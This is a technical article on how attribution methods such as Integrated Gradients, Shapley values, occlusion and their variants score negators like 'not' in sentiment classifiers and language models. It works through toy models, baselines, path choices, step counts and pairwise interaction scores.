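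The sign of the score would reveal the problem, but its size wouldn't. The multiplying model with $c = 0.5$ also outputs 0.5 for "not good", and IG gives its "not" −0.25 in "not good" and +0.25 in "not bad". That model reverses sentiment too weakly, while the additive one doesn't reverse it at all. A reader can tell the two models apart by comparing the sign of the negator's score across both phrases, but not from either phrase alone.

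### A negator that works like a switch

So far, a negator's strength has grown in proportion to $n$. A network could just as well ignore a faint "not" and then flip the sentiment abruptly once "not" is strong enough. Let the flip happen at a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(g, n) = g \cdot s(n), \qquad s(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n < t \\ -1 & \text{if } n \geq t \end{cases}$$

In any real sentence, "not" is either absent ($n = 0$) or present ($n = 1$). The threshold lies between these values, so every version of the switch gives the same output as the original model on real sentences, and no test that uses only text could tell them apart.

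IG does tell them apart. With $t = 0.1$, the path for "not good" goes like this. Over the first tenth, "good" raises the output from 0 to 0.1. Then the switch flips it from 0.1 to −0.1, a change of −0.2 that goes to "not". Over the remaining nine tenths, "good" lowers the output from −0.1 to −1, a change of −0.9. "Good" ends up with 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and "not" with −0.2. With $t = 0.9$, "good" has already raised the output to 0.9 when the flip comes, so "not" gets −1.8 and "good" gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For any threshold:

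$$\text{IG}_{\text{good}} = 2t - 1, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{not}} = -2t$$

| Model | IG: good | IG: not | Plain gradient: not | Occlusion: not | Shapley: not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Switch at 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Switch at 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Switch at 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

One technical point needs care. A perfectly sharp switch has no slope at the threshold and a slope of zero everywhere else, so a program that adds up slopes would miss the jump and give "not" nothing. Completeness isn't guaranteed for such a function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a sufficient condition for it: *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) requires that the function's steepness have an upper limit and that a slope exist at almost every point of the path. Replacing the jump with a steep straight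 ramp of width $w$, centered on $t$, meets the condition. The slope of the ramp is $-2/w$, so the negator's score is

$$\text{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_{t - w/2}^{t + w/2} \alpha \cdot \left(-\frac{2}{w}\right) d\alpha = -2t$$

The width cancels out, so the result is exact for a ramp of any width that fits between 0 and 1. The original model is the case where the ramp covers that whole distance.

Nor does the result depend on switches. Take the original model and add a term that vanishes whenever $n$ is 0 or 1:

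$$f(g, n) = g\,\left[\,1 - 2n - k\,n(1 - n)\,\right]$$

This function is smooth, and it agrees with the original on every real sentence for any $k$. For "not good", IG gives "good" a score of $-k/6$ and "not" a score of $-1 + k/6$. With $k = 6$, "not" scores zero. With $k = 9$, it scores +0.5, as if it had made the sentence more favorable. So among models that agree on every real sentence, the IG score for "not" can take any value, including one with the wrong sign.

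### Why the methods part ways

A picture from Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) explains the table. They treat the inputs as the sides of a cube, with each feature running from its baseline to its full value. For two words the cube is a square, with corners for no words, "good", "not" and "not good". Shapley values come from walks along the edges, where each step adds one whole word. IG follows the diagonal through the middle. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note that Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners. The switch doesn't change those values, so the Shapley values and the occlusion scores stay the same.

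The agreement between IG and the Shapley values in the original model was therefore a special case. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) shows that the two coincide for additive models and for simple products, and the original model, $g - 2gn$, is a sum of the two kinds. Hama and colleagues extend the agreement to a wider family, but they observe that its interactions stay the same when the inputs are swapped. Swapping the inputs of a switch gives a different function, because the adjective supplies the sentiment and the negator determines its direction.

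Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can differ on the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method gives half to each. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. They also suspect that Shapley values, like occlusion, have the weakness of relying on unfamiliar inputs. This weakness is again less serious for "not good" than for long texts.

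The preference seems less subjective with the switch, whose negator handles "not good" and "not bad" correctly and changes the output by 2 when removed. By the minimal pair test, then, the fault at $t = 0.1$ lies with the method. IG's −0.2 does correctly measure how much the output changed because of "not" while all the words were gaining strength together. This fits the general position of Sarpong and Commey, who argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its reference and path. But someone debugging a sentiment classifier has no reason to care when a half-strength "not" takes effect.

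IG also satisfies its formal guarantees here. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. Switches at 0.1 and 0.9 have different outputs at $n = 0.5$, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. "All inputs" includes every point between the embeddings of real words. This makes the guarantee much weaker for text than it sounds, since two models can give the same outputs on all real text and still fall outside it.

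Training doesn't determine the threshold $t$ either, because a model learns from its errors on real sentences, and those errors are the same for every value of $t$. So $t$ would depend on incidental factors like the network's design and its random starting values. Remedies include baselines that the model has learned to treat as a missing word and paths that stay closer to real words.

### What saturation does to a negator

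In all the versions with a sharp switch, the plain gradient of "not" at the input is zero. This is another case of saturation: the switch flips well before "not" reaches full strength, so making "not" slightly stronger or weaker changes nothing. Gradient × Input therefore gives −1 for "good" and 0 for "not". These add up to the correct total, so a completeness check would not detect a problem.

The plain gradient would thus be least informative about a negator that the model recognizes with confidence. Although the original model and the switch agree on every sentence, the gradient for "not" is zero in the switch and twice that for "good" in the original model, where the effect of "not" keeps growing up to full strength.

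*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method for large language models, adds second derivatives to the usual slopes because slopes can fail in flat regions. In the switch, the second derivatives that involve $n$ are also zero at the input, so they add nothing to the negator's score. HETA's third component would detect the negator, though, because it measures how the model's predictions change when a token is masked.

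IG avoids the zero because its path crosses the threshold, but saturation still affects how much credit "not" receives. The earlier the switch flips, the weaker "good" is then, and the smaller the change credited to "not". IG credits all later change to "good". When $t$ is below 0.25, IG ranks "good" above "not" and gives "good" a negative score, as if it were a critical word.

Only experiments can show whether trained models flip early. Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) found early saturation in the Inception image classifier. They gradually brightened 30 photographs from black, and for most of them the output had levelled off at about 20% of full brightness. The same flattening appeared before the final softmax and in the network's inner layers. If a negator in a text model took effect equally early, at $t = 0.2$, it would get −0.4 and "good" would get −0.6. These values are a guess by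 analogy, since Inception has no negators and a sharp switch is a simplification.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for a later version of Inception into an unsaturated part and a saturated part. The scores from the two parts had little in common, and the full IG scores were closer to those from the saturated part. The toy model has the same imbalance, since the only event that involves "not" is the switch at 0.1, and nine tenths of the path comes after it.

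### Signs of the same problem in trained models

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves a more general result related to the toy one. For any two-class classifier, one can construct another that predicts the same labels everywhere but has arbitrarily different gradients, except in a tiny region around the boundary between the classes. The theorem requires only the labels to match, whereas the switch matches the original model's exact numerical output on every real sentence, but not at inputs between those sentences.

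Both results show only what is possible. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing what happens in practice. They trained pairs of classifiers on film reviews, financial headlines and biographies, using four pretrained language models. The classifiers in each pair differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top, and they gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

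For texts that both models in a pair classified the same way, the study compared the top-scored quarter of tokens in each model. It divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 100%. IG averaged 56% across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a range of 35% to 82%. The plain gradient scored higher, at 68%. When the second model had untrained top layers, the IG average was still 50%, so two trained classifiers that agreed on the answer shared only slightly more top tokens than a trained and a partly untrained one.

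This result is expected if models differ at points between real sentences, but it doesn't prove that they do. The paired classifiers agreed on labels, but their probabilities may have differed. A sampling version of SHAP averaged only 65%, and differences along IG's path can't explain that, because SHAP scores words by blanking them out and never uses half-strength words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause, since two models can rely on different words when a film review contains several positive ones. A lone "not" has no such substitute, so negators may vary less between models than these averages suggest, or more if their thresholds vary. The study didn't report negators separately.

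Outside text classification, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons and also concludes that equivalent predictions don't imply equivalent explanations. Explanations differed most between families of models, such as decision trees and linear models. They also differed among neural networks, which the paper's theorem doesn't account for.

Liu and colleagues report that, in large language models, distortions occur near the start of IG's path, where all the embeddings are faint, and they think these probably contribute to its weaker results. They replaced the top-scored tokens with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger drop means better attribution scores. On narrative passages, the drop for IG was 0.77 with the 3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.2, against 1.32 for a version of Gradient × Input that uses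 norms. With Qwen2.5 of the same size, the two were nearly equal, at 1.80 and 1.81. How much IG's path harms its results seems to vary from model to model, as the threshold does in the toy example.

### Adding a sigmoid or a softmax

The toy output $f$ is a raw score. A classifier would usually turn it into a probability with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Let the probability of "positive" be $p = \sigma(10f)$, so that the model is very sure of its answers. For every input $x_i$:

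$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = 10\,p\,(1 - p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor in front is the same for every word, so it can't change their ranking by plain gradient. For "not good" in the original model, it shrinks the slope for "not" from 2 to about 0.0009 and the slope for "good" from 1 to about 0.00045, which leaves "not" with twice the plain gradient of "good".

A softmax over two classes behaves in the same way, provided that one compares the probability with the difference between the two logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general formula, where $y_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$:

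$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

The sum is the average of the logits' slopes, weighted by class probability. With two classes, the formula reduces to the slope of the logit difference times a common factor, $y_1 y_2$. With three or more, it mixes the slopes of all the classes, and the ranking can differ from the one given by any single logit.

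A single logit can mislead even with two classes. Suppose "not" also raises both logits by 0.5, so that the "positive" logit is $f/2 + n/2$ and the "negative" one is $-f/2 + n/2$. This shift cancels in the logit difference and doesn't affect the probabilities. But for the "positive" logit of "not good", IG gives "not" −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the choice of target removes the negator from the explanation. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for methods such as IG partly because a shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect them.

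Using probabilities causes a separate problem under IG. The factor $p(1 - p)$ is the same for every word at a given point on the path, but it is largest where $f$ is near zero and tiny where the model is confident. IG therefore gives extra weight to changes that happen where $f$ is near zero. Take the switch at 0.1 again. For the raw score $10f$, IG gives "good" −8 and "not" −2. For the probability, the flip takes $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27, so "not" gets −0.46. The rest of the path takes $p$ from 0.27 to nearly zero, which slightly outweighs the earlier gain from "good" and leaves it with −0.04. "Not" goes from a quarter of the score of "good" to about twelve times that score, although the classifier's answers are all unchanged.

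## How the baseline and the path change a negator's score

In a trained model, "not" is represented by an embedding instead of the toy model's single number. The points along IG's straight line from the baseline to "not" generally don't match the embedding of any word in the vocabulary. The network still produces an output at those points, but it wasn't trained on such inputs.

### Half of "not" and half of "good"

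IG moves every word at once, so with a zero baseline, the midpoint for "The film is not good" is five embeddings at half strength. IG scores "not" by adding up the effects of small increases in its strength, each measured with "good" equally scaled down. It never compares the full sentence with the same sentence minus "not".

The toy model $f = g(1 - 2n)$ shows how much this matters. Along any path from no words to "not good", the negator's score is

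$$\text{score}_{\text{not}} = -2\int_0^1 g \, dn$$

The score of "not" is −2 times the average strength of "good" while "not" is gaining strength. On IG's straight path that average is ½, which gives the −1 found earlier. The two orders behind the Shapley value are also paths. The score is −2 if "good" reaches full strength first and 0 if "not" does. Completeness holds on all three paths, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

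### What each baseline compares "not" with

Bau Lab lists four common baselines for language models. Each makes the score for "not" answer a different question.

| Baseline | What "not" is compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No signal at all | No real token has this embedding |
| Padding | The filler that brings short texts up to length | Models normally ignore it, so its embedding may be arbitrary |
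| Mask | An unknown word | Many models never learned a mask token, or have forgotten it |
| Average | A blend of the whole vocabulary | The blend is not a word either |

A fifth option, the maximum-entropy baseline, is the input for which the model's class probabilities are closest to equal. A word's score then measures how far the word moved the model's output from that point toward its final answer.

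Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that an untrained padding embedding could happen to be close to a meaningful word. In the toy model, suppose the filler in the adjective's place has a sentiment of $g'$ and the filler in the negator's place has no effect. For "not good", IG then gives "not" a score of $-(1 + g')$ and "good" a score of 0. A mildly positive filler ($g' = 0.5$) gives "not" −1.5, and a mildly negative one ($g' = -0.5$) gives it −0.5. If the filler acts just like "bad", "not" gets zero, as it should, because "bad" and "not good" produce the same output and there is no difference to explain.

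Experiments disagree about which baseline works best. Enguehard found that IG improved greatly on sentiment classifiers when the mask token replaced padding as the baseline. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared baselines on BERTAgent, a version of the language model RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. The mask baseline had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency across four collections of text, by a small but statistically significant margin. The zero, padding and average baselines were about equal. The researchers chose the zero baseline, largely because it gave the model output closest to zero, which makes the scores add up to nearly the whole output.

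One possible explanation is that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a classifier, can erase what the model learned about the mask token. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. With every token masked, models fine-tuned the usual way did worse than always picking the most common class. The researchers then masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch, which removed the problem without reducing accuracy on normal text. They suspect that less is lost when the fine-tuning dataset is small, so the mask token may have kept its meaning in Enguehard's classifiers and lost it in BERTAgent.

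*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a model be trained on the alterations used to test it, and this rule also covers baselines. Most large language models learn to predict the next token from intact text, so they have no learned representation of "no information here". The paper's model, Steerling-8B, has one because it learns by filling in masked tokens. This training makes the mask baseline familiar, but IG also uses embeddings partway between the mask token and "not", which even Steerling-8B never saw in training.

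Aghababaei and colleagues also make one of the few direct observations about negators in this literature. They report that with a zero baseline and 300 steps, negations often got most of the score. In an example containing "are not lazy", "not" got most of it, but they wanted "not" and "lazy" to share it. They therefore used a grammatical parser to group related words and added up the scores in each group. Their finding is the opposite of the complaint that IG neglects negation, and it resembles the toy result, where "not" got −1 and "good" got 0. They give an example but no count, so we can't tell how often IG behaves this way.

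### Discretized IG bends the path

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their method starts at the actual word and works back to a padding baseline in $m$ steps, each with two parts.

1. Find an anchor. The program looks at the current word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary and picks one. The "greedy" version picks the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment in part 2. The "max-count" version picks the one with the most dimensions that need no adjustment.
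2. Adjust the anchor. Every dimension has to lie between the current word's value and the baseline's, so that the path never doubles back. Dimensions that already do so stay as they are. The program resets the others to the current word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline.

Suppose the word is at (0.8, 0.6), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (0.5, 0.9) and $m$ is 10. The anchor's first value lies between 0 and 0.8, so it stays. Its second value is above 0.6, so it becomes 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54. The path goes through (0.5, 0.54), and the search continues from the anchor. The score multiplies the slope at each point by the distance to the next one:

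$$\text{DIG}_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\left(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\right)$$

Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the greedy version cut this distance from 0.344 to 0.229, so the points were closer to real words but still not on them. Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of film reviews and reported that Discretized IG beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations.

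Keeping the path near real words may not be enough for negation, because all the words still move together. Enguehard objects that the intermediate sentences can differ in meaning from the original. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings, so the path for "good" could pass near "bad". Some of the slopes for "not" would then be measured in a sentence closer to "not bad". In the toy formula, that would lower the average value of $g$ and shrink the negator's score.

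Enguehard's experiments also suggest that much of the advantage of Discretized IG came from the choice of baseline. Enguehard closely followed Sanyal and Ren's design but used the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2 after removing the top-scored 20% of words (higher is better). The padding results are from Sanyal and Ren, using the greedy version of their method, and the mask results are from Enguehard.

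| Model | IG, padding | Discretized IG, padding | IG, mask | Discretized IG, mask | Sequential IG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

With the mask baseline, ordinary IG beat Discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Comparing numbers across two papers is risky, but the DistilBERT numbers look comparable because Gradient × Input, which uses no baseline, scored 0.112 in both. On BERT it scored 0.168 in one paper and 0.092 in the other, so something besides the baseline must have differed.

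### Sequential IG moves one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, keeps every other word at full strength and moves only the word it is scoring. To score "not", the path runs from "The film is [mask] good" to "The film is not good". Let $u$ be the mask embedding and $x^{(i)}(\alpha)$ the sentence in which word $i$ has the embedding $u + \alpha(x_i - u)$. For dimension $j$ of that word:

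$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - u_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x^{(i)}(\alpha)\right)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

The word's score is the sum over its dimensions. To see what that sum equals, write $h(\alpha) = f(x^{(i)}(\alpha))$ for the output along the path. Only word $i$ moves, so by the chain rule

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_j (x_{ij} - u_j)\,\frac{\partial f\left(x^{(i)}(\alpha)\right)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

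The right-hand side is what Sequential IG integrates, summed over dimensions. The integral of a slope is the total change, so

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

Enguehard states this result as a form of completeness for single words. The result means that Sequential IG is occlusion with a mask token. For "not", the score is the output for "The film is not good" minus the output for "The film is [mask] good". If the toy model treats the mask as no negator, the score is −2, regardless of where a switch-like negator has its threshold. The half-strength embeddings no longer affect the score because their effects cancel.

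Sequential IG therefore can't miss a negator that changes the output when the mask token replaces it. It also inherits the weaknesses of occlusion:

- The scores don't add up to the output. Enguehard measured an average gap of 4.82 on BERT, compared with 0.304 for IG.
- Repeated negators can hide each other. In "It isn't good, not at all", masking "not" leaves "n't" in place, so the output may barely change.
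- The model may guess the missing word. BERT learned to fill in masks, and if it treats "[mask] good" as possibly "not good", the score shrinks. In the toy model, a mask that acts like a "not" of strength 0.2 lowers the score from −2 to −1.6.

Enguehard also divides all of a sentence's scores by their overall size. This preserves their ranking but loses their original scale. If every score were a hundred times smaller, the final scores would be the same, so a model that barely reacts to "not" could look as though it reacts strongly. Judging whether a negator got enough weight requires the scores from before this division.

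There seems to be little reason to compute the integral if only word scores are needed. Masking each word of a 25-word sentence in turn takes 26 runs of the model, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 forward and backward passes. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 long film reviews with BERT on one graphics processor. The integral also gives a score for each embedding dimension, but the word score adds these together. Approximating the integral in a finite number of steps introduces error. On BERT, comprehensiveness fell from 0.392 with 50 steps to 0.373 with 10, though the exact scores don't depend on the number of steps. Enguehard compared Sequential IG with five gradient-based methods but not with plain occlusion.

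Sequential IG beat IG on comprehensiveness in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations. None of the paper's four example sentences contains a negator. Aghababaei and colleagues used a zero baseline and found an improvement only in comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens, with ten times the running time.

Because of the equality above, results for occlusion with a mask also apply to Sequential IG. Madsen and colleagues masked words in order of their scores and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking. On SST-2, with a model trained on masks, occlusion scored 51.6 and IG 31.8. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial reading puzzles, the two methods scored 40.2 and 40.3. The test favors occlusion because occlusion also removes words by masking them.

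The same reasoning suggests a baseline for ordinary IG that needs no mask. For "The film is not good", the baseline can be "The film is also good". If "also" and "not" are one token each, only one embedding differs, so every other word scores zero and "not" gets the whole difference in output. This is the one-feature case that the sensitivity axiom covers. But a minimal pair test gives the same score without gradients.

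### How many steps are enough

If a negator takes effect abruptly, the points that a program samples along the path can miss it. Take the toy switch with its threshold at 0.15 and replace the jump with a ramp 0.01 wide. With samples at equal intervals up to the real input, "not good" gets these scores:

| Steps | good | not | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 20% |
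| 20 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.25 | 125% |
| 50 | −0.72 | 0 | −0.72 | 28% |
| 100 | −0.71 | −0.30 | −1.01 | 1% |
| Exact | −0.70 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 0% |

With 10 or 50 steps, no sample lands on the ramp, so "not" gets a score of zero. With 20 steps, one sample does, and its steep slope is applied to a much longer stretch of the path than the ramp covers.

*The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. They used the maximum-entropy baseline to score 100 texts from each of three datasets, then compared the sum of the scores with the true difference in output. For a large BERT model that classifies news articles, more than 60 of the 100 texts came within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 did so by 1,000. A few still had errors above 700% after 5,000 steps. Adding steps sometimes increased the error. The slope was near zero along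 most of the path and changed sharply at a few points, whose positions varied from text to text.

The error also tended to concentrate on particular words, so one negator's score could be badly wrong in an otherwise reasonable explanation. Average faithfulness scores are unlikely to reveal this. Aghababaei and colleagues found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely changed beyond 50 steps, even though the error in the sum kept falling until about 300. Makino and colleagues recommend adding steps for each text until that error is small.

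### The dispute over large language models

Liu and colleagues argue that integrating along a path makes attribution worse for large language models. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicts "liberal" in a text that mentions Columbia. "Columbia" stands out when tokens are scored by the size of the gradient at the real input. IG, with a zero baseline and 20 steps, gives so much weight to the first few tokens that "Columbia" no longer stands out.

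Liu and colleagues then looked at the slopes along the path. At about 1% of full strength, the slopes were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to direct attention to the first tokens regardless of their content. Around the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest slopes, although they were irrelevant to the prediction.

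"Not" is a function word too, so this distortion could make its score too high as easily as too low. A large IG score for "not" is weak evidence that the model used the negation if "and" scores just as highly. A useful control would be to put a word that doesn't reverse the sentiment in the same position, as in "The film is now good".

Liu and colleagues' benchmark gave more mixed results than this example. They compared IG with Gradient × Input on six models and two tasks, testing each method by replacing its top-scored tokens with zeros. IG did worse in six of the twelve settings and about equally well in five. It did better only on German-to-English translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, where it beat every other method.

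Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, also found that the plain gradient often beat IG. They gave six models prompts with 10 to 100 worked examples of a rule, nearly all of them ambiguous. For instance, turning two letters into four could mean "add two" or "double". A single example, such as turning three letters into five, showed which rule was right. A good method should rank that example in the top two. Erasing examples one at a time worked best. Ye and colleagues call this somewhat obvious, because the task can't be solved without the deciding example.

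Datta, Wang and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion in a 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that IG reliably captures how much each example in a prompt influences the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, in agreement with methods that don't use gradients. If attention sinks always dominated IG, one would expect the earliest examples to score highest.

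The studies of IG differ in several ways that could account for the conflict:

| Study | Models | Baseline | Target | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Six language models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Zero | Logit of the next token | Blank out top-scored tokens |
| Ye and colleagues | Six fine-tuned language models, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Zero | Probability of the answer | Find the deciding example |
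| Enguehard | Three BERT-type classifiers | Mask or padding | Sentiment | Remove or keep top-scored words |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | One RoBERTa model | Four compared, zero chosen | Agency rating | Remove or keep top-scored words |

The sign of the scores may matter most. Liu and colleagues take the norm of each token's IG scores, which removes the sign. On SST-2, Madsen and colleagues found that IG scored 31.8 with signs and 13.7 without, partly because only signed scores can separate the words that support a prediction from those that oppose it. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against unsigned IG, but less clearly against the signed version that a study of negation would use.

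Ye and colleagues also gave the two methods different targets. They used the plain gradient to explain why the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one, but used IG to explain only the right answer's probability. Earlier work had found explaining the preference more effective, so IG was at a disadvantage.

The way a test removes tokens can by itself determine the result. For the smallest Gemma-3 model on narrative passages, Gradient × Input scored well above IG when tokens were replaced with zeros, 1.56 to 0.69, but the two methods nearly tied when tokens were replaced with padding, 0.80 to 0.81. The argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* implies that neither replacement is sound for these models, because they weren't trained with either one. This objection applies equally to the zero baseline and to the tests used to criticize it.

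There is little evidence for larger models, partly because IG needs so much memory. For that reason, *ICE* (2026), a study of how to test explanations, left IG out for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Of the two studies of examples in prompts, the one by Ye and colleagues is closer to negation, because its deciding example settles the rule only in combination with another example, much as "not" has its effect only in combination with "good". IG often did worse than the plain gradient in that study.

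## Negation as a joint effect of several words

The negative meaning of "not good" comes from the two words together, not from either alone. This raises the question of whether attribution methods should score groups of words as well as single words.

### What a list of word scores leaves out

For the toy model $f = g(1 - 2n)$, which reverses the adjective's sentiment, IG gave "good" 0 and "not" −1. Now take a model that ignores adjectives and treats "not" as a bad sign:

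$$h(g, n) = -n$$

For "not good", IG again gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, as do the Shapley values, and the outputs of $f$ and $h$ are also identical. These scores therefore can't distinguish $f$, which reverses sentiment perfectly, from $h$, which can't reverse anything. Occlusion distinguishes $f$ from $h$, but it gives "good" −1 and "not" −2 both for $f$ and for $-g - 2n$, in which both words indicate negative sentiment.

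Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, argue that single-word scores lump interactions together, so a large score could come from the word itself or from its combination with its neighbors. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on, the same structure as double negation. With a zero baseline, IG gives the same scores when both inputs are on as when both are off.

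The best defence of single-word scores is that they include the joint effect and divide it between the words by a stated rule. The toy function is $g - 2gn$. Shapley values give the $g$ term to "good" and split the −2 from the product equally, so "good" gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" gets 0 − 1 = −1. IG splits a simple product in the same way. A score of −1 is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model used "not". Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose a way to score pairs, but they still consider single-word scores quite useful, for example to find out whether a model relies on words associated with a race, gender or religion.

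The argument also holds only for one sentence at a time. In "not bad", the negator's score is +1 for $f$ and −1 for $h$, so its sign distinguishes the two models, as with the additive model earlier.

### Scoring the pair

The simplest pair score is the second difference. It takes the output with both words, subtracts the output with each word alone, and adds back the output with neither:

$$\delta = f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{good}) - f(\text{not}) + f(\text{neither})$$

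If the words contribute independently, this is zero. For the toy model it is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2.

In a longer sentence, the second difference depends on which other words are present. The Shapley-Taylor index averages it over sets $T$ of other words. For a sentence of $d$ words, the score of the pair $i, j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{d} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i, j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij} f(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}}$$

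Each word's own score is the change it causes when added to an empty input. Together with the pair's score, these scores satisfy completeness. For "not good", "good" gets 1, "not" gets 0 and the pair gets −2. This is probably the clearest description of the toy model so far, because it separates the praise in "good" from its reversal.

Pairs may still be too small. For two negators, the earlier double-negation model is $g(1 - 2n_1)(1 - 2n_2)$, which expands to include a three-word term with a coefficient of 4. If the index stops at pairs, it must divide that 4 equally among the three pairs. Each pairing of a "not" with "good" then gets −2 + 4/3 = −2/3, and the pair of negators gets +4/3, even though the negators have no effect without "good". Allowing groups of three fixes this but makes the explanation longer.

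Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies IG to itself. The IG score of "not" is a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among the words in turn. The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\left(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

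A word's score with itself has an extra term that uses the ordinary slope:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha\, d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2 \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

In the toy model, the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so the cross term is −0.5. The term for "good" with itself is the average of $1 - 2\alpha\beta$, or 0.5, and the term for "not" with itself is the average of $-2\alpha\beta$, or −0.5.

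| | good | not | Row sum (IG score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The four cells add up to −1, the model's output. For $h$, the only nonzero cell would be the one pairing "not" with itself, at −1, so the table distinguishes the two models, which IG could not do.

The cross term is much smaller than the second difference of −2 because IG divides a product equally between its two factors. Applying IG twice splits $-2gn$ into four equal parts of −0.5, one in each cell, so half of the joint effect is on the diagonal. Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal cell as a word's main effect after subtracting its interactions. That interpretation doesn't fit "not" here, because its diagonal cell is −0.5 although the word has no effect alone.

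Integrated Hessians also depends on half-strength words, as IG does. For the switch that flips at a threshold $t$, with its jump replaced by a very steep ramp, the cross term works out to $2t \ln t$:

| Model | IG: not | Integrated Hessians: cross term | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Switch at 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.46 | −2 |
| Switch at 0.5 | −1 | −0.69 | −2 |
| Switch at 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.19 | −2 |

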